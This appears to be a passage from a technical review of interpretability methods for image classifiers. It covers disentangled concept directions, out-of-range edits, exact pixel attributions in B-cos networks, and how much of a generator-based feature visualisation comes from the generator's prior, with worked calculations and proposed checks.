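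They had learned the direction for "necktie" from labelled photographs. Their baseline method fits each activation to the label, and for a yes-or-no label the result points from the average activations without the concept to the average activations with it:

d = mean(with necktie) − mean(without necktie)

Suppose that 30% of the people with neckties have moustaches, compared with 5% of the others (invented figures), and that the code represents the two properties along separate directions u. If nothing else differs between the groups, then

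d = u_necktie + 0.25 u_moustache

One step along d adds a quarter of the moustache direction, and four steps add all of it. The generator draws a moustache because the edit contains that direction, so the moustache is not a generator error.

To remove the overlap, Erogullari and colleagues train the directions for all the concepts together and add a penalty for any that are not at right angles:

L = L_directions + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

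The rows of C are the concept directions, scaled to unit length, so CCᵀ holds the cosine similarity of every pair. The penalty is zero when the directions are all at right angles to each other. With the new direction, the edit added the necktie and largely avoided the other changes, though the evidence is a small set of example pictures.

A test of whether the directions still identify their concepts measured how well each one separates photographs with the concept from those without it. For 40 facial attributes in a VGG16 classifier, a moderate α made the directions almost perfectly orthogonal and slightly improved the average separation, but a very large α ruined it. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young".

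Erogullari and colleagues also measured how much harm overlapping directions can do. They put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a blond-hair classifier would learn to rely on the timestamp. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Suppressing the original timestamp direction helped a little on photographs with timestamps, but accuracy dropped significantly on clean photographs. When they suppressed the orthogonal direction instead, the classifier did well on both.

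Whether to remove a correlation depends on where the direction came from. A direction for "necktie" is an estimate of a concept that people defined in advance, so removing its correlation with moustaches improves the estimate. But if an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary responds to both neckties and moustaches, that is a fact about the network, and an edit that separated the two would show a different feature.

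Orthogonal directions also do nothing about correlations in the generator, which caused the error in the two-pixel example. To find out where an unwanted moustache came from, the researcher can compare the change requested in the activations with the change obtained:

requested: h′ − h

obtained: f(x′) − f(x̃)

If the requested change already contains some of the moustache direction, the edit introduced the moustache. If only the obtained change contains it, the generator or the translator added the moustache. This comparison works only for properties that the explained network represents.

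### When an edit goes too far

Whether an edit raises or lowers a concept affects how easily it pushes activations outside the range in the training data. Neukirch and colleagues found that lowering a concept worked better, and they suspect that raising one produces feature vectors longer than any in the training data.

A calculation supports this. Suppose a concept accounts for 30% of the squared length of a feature vector and is at right angles to the rest. Cutting the concept to a quarter gives a length of

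√(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25²) ≈ 0.85

times the original. Multiplying it by 4 gives

√(0.7 + 0.3 × 4²) ≈ 2.35

Removing the concept completely would still leave 84% of the length, whereas there is no limit to how far a researcher can raise it.

Unusual combinations of features can evidently worsen the match between the requested features and those of the generated picture, even when the feature vectors are of ordinary length. Neukirch and colleagues also blended the feature maps of two photographs and generated pictures from the mixtures. The match was typically worst for an equal blend, although averaging two vectors cannot produce one longer than both.

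A standard way to detect unusual combinations is the Mahalanobis distance:

M² = (h′ − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h′ − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training activations and C is now their covariance. Suppose two concepts each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both have a strength of 1, M² is about 1. If one is at 1 and the other at −1, M² is 20, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

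This conflicts with the previous remedy. Correlated concepts usually change together, so changing only one produces combinations that are rare in the training data. The more cleanly an edit isolates one concept, the more likely it is to leave the range where the generator is reliable.

Neukirch and colleagues say that FeatInv still needs a way to detect feature maps outside its range. Besides using the Mahalanobis distance, a researcher could re-encode each edited picture and compare its activations with those the edit specified. If the match is much worse than for the unedited reconstruction, the generator has not produced what the edit specified. Raising a concept in small steps also helps. If an eye reddens gradually up to a factor of 3 and the background suddenly changes at 4, this suggests that the last picture is outside the range.

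### Tracing a concept to the pixels without a generator

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) avoid all these problems by not generating a picture. They divide a concept's activation on a photograph among the photograph's pixels, and the shares add up exactly to the activation. They divide each label's score among the concepts in the same way. For one school bus, the concept of yellow contributed 4.3% of the score.

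An ordinary network doesn't allow such an exact division, partly because its layers add constants (biases) that belong to no pixel. FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have no biases. Each unit computes

y = (w·x) |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where w has length 1 and B is a fixed number. For a given input, the cosine is just a number, so y is a weighted sum of the inputs. Chaining such layers gives another weighted sum, all the way back to the pixels. The sparse autoencoder that supplies the concepts has no biases in its encoder either, and the later layers receive only what it reconstructs. No information can bypass the concepts on its way to the label.

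This ties the explanation much more closely to the original photograph, because every share belongs to one of its pixels. Nothing is reconstructed, so there is no drift, and no generator prior can add details. When concepts were deleted in order of importance, the scores and accuracy fell faster with FaCT's ranking than with rankings from approximate methods.

FaCT requires a specially built network, so it can't explain an existing ResNet50 with ordinary layers. It inserts the autoencoder into a B-cos network, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. The explanation is exact for the resulting network but only approximate for the B-cos network without the autoencoder.

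An exact division of the output among pixels also doesn't establish causal faithfulness, since a pixel with a share of zero can still have a large effect if changing it changes the weights of the others. Suppose a single unit has B = 2 and w = (1, 0), and its two input pixels have the values 3 and 4. The cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, all of which is assigned to the first pixel. But if the second pixel changes from 4 to 0, the cosine rises to 1 and the output to 3.

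In a study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, 38 volunteers saw the ten photographs that activate a concept most, with or without the maps, and rated how interpretable the concept seemed. Among concepts that were hard to interpret from the photographs alone, the maps raised the average rating by about half a point on a five-point scale for early layers, and by less for late ones. The gains were largest for simple patterns such as upward-facing curves. The study did not test whether the volunteers' interpretations were correct.

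Lang and colleagues point out that a heatmap can show which areas of an image to change but not how to change them. If the heatmap marks a bird's eye, and editing the eye from red to brown lowers the activation, this suggests that the colour matters.

For a B-cos network, a researcher could compare the edit with the network's contribution map. If an edit changes the eye and the background, but the map assigns nearly all of the activation to the eye, the background change is more likely to be irrelevant. Since a region with a share of zero can still affect the activation, the researcher would still have to change only the background in the original photograph and check whether the activation changes.

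## How much of a picture made without an original comes from the generator?

A picture synthesised to excite a unit has no original, so there is no drift to measure. Suppose a search for an image that excites a classifier's "lawn mower" unit ends in a picture of a mower on grass. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to argue for synthesis. It argues that grass in a synthesised image, unlike grass in a photograph, is evidence that the unit responds to grass. That would be right if the search added only things that raise the activation, but a generator that has mostly seen mowers on lawns may draw the grass whether or not the unit responds to it.

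### Why a search over pixels ends in noise

Without a generator, the search follows the gradient g, which gives the change in activation per unit change in each pixel value. If every value moves by a small step ε in whichever direction helps, the activation rises by about

ε Σ |gᵢ|

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average |gᵢ| is 0.01 (an invented figure), a step of 0.01 in every value, too small for people to see, raises the activation by about 15. The changes don't have to form an object, so the search usually finds a faint pattern spread over the whole image long before it finds a mower. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) notes that each convolutional block also adds checkerboard patterns to the gradient.

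Early methods suppressed noise by blurring the image during the search, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or shifting the image at random. Unlike a generator, these methods contain no information about what objects look like.

Nguyen and colleagues used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to rebuild ImageNet photographs from a late layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. They searched over its latent codes, applying a small penalty to large codes and keeping each number in the code within a range based on its values for real photographs. They chose the settings by trying random combinations and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so a more natural picture is not better evidence of what the unit prefers.

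The generator also depended on the network being explained, because it was trained to invert CaffeNet's features. Nguyen and colleagues got their best pictures for CaffeNet, worse ones for GoogLeNet and the worst for ResNet50. They suggest that the generator works better on architectures similar to CaffeNet, or that deeper networks pass back a poorer gradient. In either case, a poor picture of a ResNet50 unit is weak evidence about the unit.

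### Testing whether the prior was too strong

To test whether their pictures reflected what the unit responds to or only the prior, Nguyen and colleagues kept the generator fixed and changed the network. They trained three classifiers with CaffeNet's design, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and a copy of each class with altered photographs. For one classifier they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. The generator had learned only from ordinary photographs, yet the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. Pictures for the ordinary classes in the same networks often looked normal.

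A unit can therefore override the generator's prior, but the natural colours in an ordinary unit's picture may still come from the generator. One of these classifiers was trained to distinguish ordinary goldfish from recoloured ones, so its units had to respond to colour. A classifier trained without recoloured goldfish may hardly use colour, and the generator would probably still make the fish orange.

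Nguyen and colleagues also tested composition, since some pictures showed a whole object in a standard pose while others showed patches of fur or a bus at the edge of the frame. They took five classes that gave these odd pictures, moved the photographs with standard views into new classes, and trained a classifier on the old and new classes together. The units for the new classes produced standard views. Before the move, such views had made up between 2% (school buses) and 18% (cups) of the photographs in the five classes, compared with 49% for bramblings. The researchers conclude that the odd pictures reflect varied training photographs. That seems mostly right, although joysticks often gave standard views with 19% of such photographs, and cups didn't with 18%.

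### How the prior and the activation combine

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats an explanation as a distribution of pictures, q, instead of one best picture. The pictures should excite the feature, so their mean activation has to reach some level m. They should also look natural, so q should stay as close as possible to the prior p, as measured by the KL divergence. The solution is

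q_β(x) = p(x) exp(β a(x)) / Z(β)

where a(x) is the activation for image x, β ≥ 0 sets how strongly it counts, and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of q_β/p, which is β a(x) − log Z(β). For any other distribution q, this gives

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ q_β) + β E_q[a] − log Z(β)

If q reaches the required mean, the last two terms add up to at least βm − log Z(β). The first term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q_β. So if β gives q_β a mean of exactly m, every other distribution that reaches m is further from the prior.

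Suppose 99% of the images in the prior are of a common kind that gives an activation of 1, and 1% are of a rare kind that gives 3. The odds of drawing a rare image are then (0.01 / 0.99) × exp(2β):

| β | Rare kind's share of the pictures | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 7% | 1.14 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.61 |
| 4 | 97% | 2.94 |

At β = 1, a viewer who sees nine pictures will probably see at most one of the rare kind, and will conclude that the feature responds to the common kind. At β = 4, nearly all nine will be of the rare kind. Both sets are correct descriptions of the feature, but what the viewer concludes depends on the researcher's choice of β.

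A search for the top photographs in effect uses a cut-off, which is cruder. A cut-off below 1 leaves the rare kind at 1% of the images, and a cut-off between 1 and 3 raises it to 100%.

The rare share also depends on the generator. If the rare kind made up only 0.1% of a second generator's training images, the rare share at β = 4 would fall from 97% to 75%. Matching the mean activation instead of β removes this particular difference, because in this example a mean of 2 always requires an equal mix. Reporting the mean activation is therefore more useful than reporting β when comparing generators.

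The formula also shows which parts of a picture come entirely from the prior. If two images have the same activation, the exponential factor is the same for both, so

q_β(x) / q_β(y) = p(x) / p(y)

In the two-pixel example, the unit reads only the first pixel, so (1, 1) stays nine times as common as (1, 0) at every β. Raising β from 0 to 4 makes the first pixel white in 98% of pictures instead of 50%, and the second pixel white in 89%, although the unit never reads it. The grass under the mower can appear in the same way, because raising β does nothing to remove the grass if the unit ignores the ground.

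### Drawing pictures from the formula

*A Distributional View* introduces EnergyDPS, a method for sampling from q_β that steers a diffusion model as it removes noise. At each step, EnergyDPS predicts the finished image and changes the current noisy image slightly in the direction that raises the feature's activation in that prediction. Exact sampling would require the tilted distribution at every noise level, which nobody can compute in general, so EnergyDPS only approximates the formula. It also stops steering whenever the activation exceeds a cap. The proportions of common and rare images it produces may therefore differ from those the formula gives.

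One feature of DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels, behaved much like the example above. At lower activations, the pictures showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court. At higher activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball but the surroundings varied more, so someone who saw only the pictures from the highest activations would miss the court.

For another feature, the paper measured how far the pictures moved from the generator's usual output using KID, which, like FID, measures the distance between sets of images. Unsteered pictures had a mean activation of about 0.001 and a KID of 0.32. Steering them to mean activations of 6, 10 and 16 raised the KID to 30, 49 and 65. The feature clearly influences the picture, but KID does not measure whether the feature responds to those changes.

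A further experiment shows that very different pictures can excite a feature about equally. The paper added a second objective, similarity to a text about a great white shark, and adjusted the steering to keep the feature's activation between 16.1 and 17.7. As the similarity score rose from 4 to 41, the content of the pictures changed completely. The same happened when the second objective was similarity to a reference image. The paper concludes that an added objective can dominate the explanation. Without one, the generator prior determines which of these pictures is produced.

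### How the pictures scored

The paper compares three methods on 100 random DINOv3 features with high activations. MACO, by Fel and colleagues (2023), searches directly over images, and DiffExplainer, by Pennisi and colleagues (2025), searches for a prompt for a text-to-image model. All three methods targeted activations similar to those of the top four photographs. QualiCLIP and NRQM score image quality automatically. Raters saw four pictures at a time, without the method's name, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the pictures shared a concept.

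| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.579 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity, average of four people | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The human averages come from the four raters' separate scores. The paper's own summary gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which don't match those scores and reverse the order of the two older methods, but EnergyDPS ranks first either way. The raters disagreed a lot, with one giving MACO an average of 1.02 and another 2.77. The MACO baseline may also differ from the published method. Fel and colleagues call theirs "magnitude constrained optimization", but the paper expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a search that makes the image stable under simple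 transformations.

None of these scores measures whether a picture shows the right property. Four clear pictures of dogs would get a high clarity score whatever the feature responds to. The quality scores have the same weakness, as a test with a different prior shows. When the ImageNet diffusion model was replaced with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, QualiCLIP fell from 0.579 to 0.479, still above MACO and DiffExplainer, and NRQM hardly changed (6.74 against 6.78). The paper cites the drop as a sign that a narrow prior distorts explanations. It is more worrying that the scores changed so little, because a generator trained only on faces is a poor choice for features that respond to wings, mesh or candles.

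A comparison with individual neurons is more informative because it kept the method and the generator the same. GPT-5.4 gave pictures of 100 random neurons an average clarity of 2.24, compared with 2.90 for 100 random dictionary features. Only 28% of the neurons passed a threshold of 2.5, compared with 74% of the features. The generator alone therefore doesn't make every set of pictures look coherent. The comparison used a single AI rater, and the paper calls it a pilot.

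### What the other methods hold fixed

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein search the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. Their sampler adds no randomness after the initial noise, so the image depends only on that noise and the vectors that normally carry the text. They adjust both, with separate text vectors for each sampling step, to maximise any score they can compute from the image. Because the vectors don't have to correspond to words, the search can reach images that nobody has a description for.

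DiffExplainer adjusts less. In the DINOv3 comparison, it adjusted only five vectors after the words "photo of", and the diffusion model determined the rest of the picture. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search further, to real words, so that people can read the resulting prompt. It leaves blanks in a sentence, has the language model BERT fill them in, and adjusts BERT's input until Stable Diffusion's pictures excite the chosen units.

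VITAL, by Gorgun, Schiele and Fischer (2025), keeps the picture natural without an image generator by matching the feature statistics of real images, so its prior depends on which real images supply the statistics. *A Distributional View* groups VITAL with methods that search for a single best image but doesn't include it in the experiments.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski use Stable Diffusion to generate pictures that explain its own features. They search its compressed image codes, starting from a picture the model makes with a given feature turned up. Every search they tried without such a starting picture ended in noise.

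| Method | What the search changes | What keeps the picture natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | The code of a GAN-style generator | The generator and limits on the code |
| DiG-IN | Starting noise and text vectors at every step | Stable Diffusion |
| DiffExplainer | A few free vectors in the prompt | Stable Diffusion and the short prompt |
| DEXTER | Words in the prompt | Stable Diffusion and the vocabulary |
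| VITAL | The image | Statistics of real images' features |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | A compressed image code | The starting picture and several penalties |
| EnergyDPS | Each denoising step | A diffusion model without text |

The starting picture can account for much of the result. Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualised each feature at up to three stages of the denoising process. For one feature, two stages gave human figures, but the third gave plain images that resembled the starting picture. For another feature, the search revealed a pattern that was not obvious in the top images. Those images had no object or texture in common, but the synthesised pictures showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the researchers then found that the top images shared this diagonal composition. However, the synthesised pictures had activations of up to 10.6, while ordinary use of the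 model never took the feature above 3 or 4, so they show the feature well outside its normal range.

### What a prompt leaves out

*A Distributional View* objects that a prompt cannot express many of the things a feature responds to, such as a fine texture or a mixture of unrelated patterns. The identity used to derive q_β makes this precise. If q is a distribution that some prompt can produce, and its mean activation is at least m,

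KL(q ‖ p) ≥ KL(q_β ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ q_β)

The last term is the penalty for using a prompt, and it is zero only if a prompt can reproduce q_β exactly. The theorem doesn't give the size of this penalty for any real feature. It also applies to every restricted search, including one over the images a GAN can generate.

The experiments don't isolate the penalty either. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, so the difference in their scores combines the effects of the prompt and the prior. The paper reports only one feature for DEXTER, a clear failure in which it reached an activation of 1.4 while the other methods reached about 15.

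Carnemolla and colleagues provide some indirect support for the objection. They asked 100 people to compare pictures with the areas of photographs that a classifier relied on. People preferred DEXTER's pictures for similarity in meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's for similarity in shape, texture and colour, as one would expect if ordinary words convey the kind of object better than its appearance. They also answered that there was no similarity less often for DEXTER.

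A text prompt can also contribute to the picture, as it can in text-guided reconstructions. DiG-IN usually starts from a prompt that names the class, so an image of a koala is not evidence that the search discovered koalas. The changes the search makes to the first image are more informative.

### Do synthesised pictures help people predict a unit's response?

A good explanation of a unit should let people predict its response to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested how well synthesised pictures and photographs do this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw either synthesised pictures or photographs that strongly activated a unit, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with the synthesised pictures and 92% with the photographs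 (guessing would give 50%). They were also faster and more confident with the photographs.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. People had to say which of two patches, placed over different parts of a photograph, would change the unit's activation more. They answered correctly about two thirds of the time with either synthesised pictures or strongly activating photographs as examples, and 60% of the time with no examples.

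Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such pictures can be entirely wrong. They built networks in which a unit responds normally to photographs, but a search for the image that activates it most produces an arbitrary pattern they chose. They also found that ordinary networks process synthesised pictures and photographs along quite different paths through their layers, and proved that only a very small set of functions can be reliably understood from this kind of picture.

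The synthesised pictures in these studies came from the method of Olah and colleagues (2017), which optimises the image directly and has no learned generator. The human experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about GANs, Stable Diffusion or EnergyDPS. A generator might make the pictures more helpful by making them easier to recognise, or less helpful by adding things the unit ignores. It should also make the trick with the manipulated networks harder, because the trick depends on synthesised pictures being unlike photographs. The closest evidence for diffusion models is the test by Gu and colleagues, in which generated pictures helped an AI judge less than photographs that barely activate the feature did.

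Repeating the first experiment with a generator would not be enough, because correlations in the data also help people guess a unit's response. Someone who wrongly believed that the unit in the two-pixel example reads the second pixel would still predict its response correctly for 90% of ordinary images. The test needs images in which correlated features appear separately, such as a mower on concrete and a lawn without a mower.

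*A Distributional View* argues against relying on photographs partly because searching them is slow. It reports 4,252 seconds per sample for searching ImageNet, compared with 96 for EnergyDPS. But one pass through the photographs can record the activations of every feature, so the time per feature can be far lower.

### Checks on a synthesised picture

The easiest way to check how much the generator contributes is to regenerate the picture from several seeds. But as with reconstructions, a detail that appears every time may still come from the generator's prior. The starting prompt or image should also vary, because it can determine much of the content.

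Changing β gives more information, especially if the series begins with unsteered pictures at β = 0. Suppose that grass raises the activation by Δ in images that are otherwise the same. The formula then gives

odds of grass at β = odds of grass in the prior × exp(βΔ)

If Δ is zero, the share of mowers that stand on grass should stay the same as β rises. If Δ is 0.5, β = 4 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A generator that already puts 90% of its mowers on grass would then put 98.5% there, a change too small to notice in a handful of pictures, while one that starts at 10% would rise to 45%. The check therefore works best when the suspected property is uncommon in the prior. It is only approximate with a sampler such as EnergyDPS.

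A second generator, ideally one trained on quite different images, can help show which details came from the first. Suppose the first picture shows a mower on grass. If a model trained on shop catalogues draws mowers on a white background and the unit responds just as strongly, the grass probably came from the first generator's prior. If both generators draw grass, they may have learned the same correlation between mowers and grass.

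The best way to check what a generated picture suggests about a classifier is to test the classifier on real photographs. Augustin and colleagues used a generator to search for images on which CLIP, which labels an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, disagreed with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The synthesised pictures suggested that CLIP labels waffles as "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon", so the researchers looked for real images of both. For two real pictures of waffles, CLIP's confidence in "waffle iron" was 1.00, while the ConvNeXt's was 0.18 for one and 0.02 for the other. These results confirm that the error also occurs on real images, but they don't show how often.

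For the mower, the researcher would compare average activations for four groups of photographs (the figures are invented):

| | On grass | Without grass |
|---|---|---|
| Mower | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| No mower | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Here the unit responds to the mower, and the grass in the picture came almost entirely from the generator. If the unit's response to mowers without grass averaged only 5, the grass might well be contributing, but shop photographs also differ from garden photographs in lighting and background. Replacing only the lawn in the garden photographs with concrete would show whether the grass itself makes the difference.
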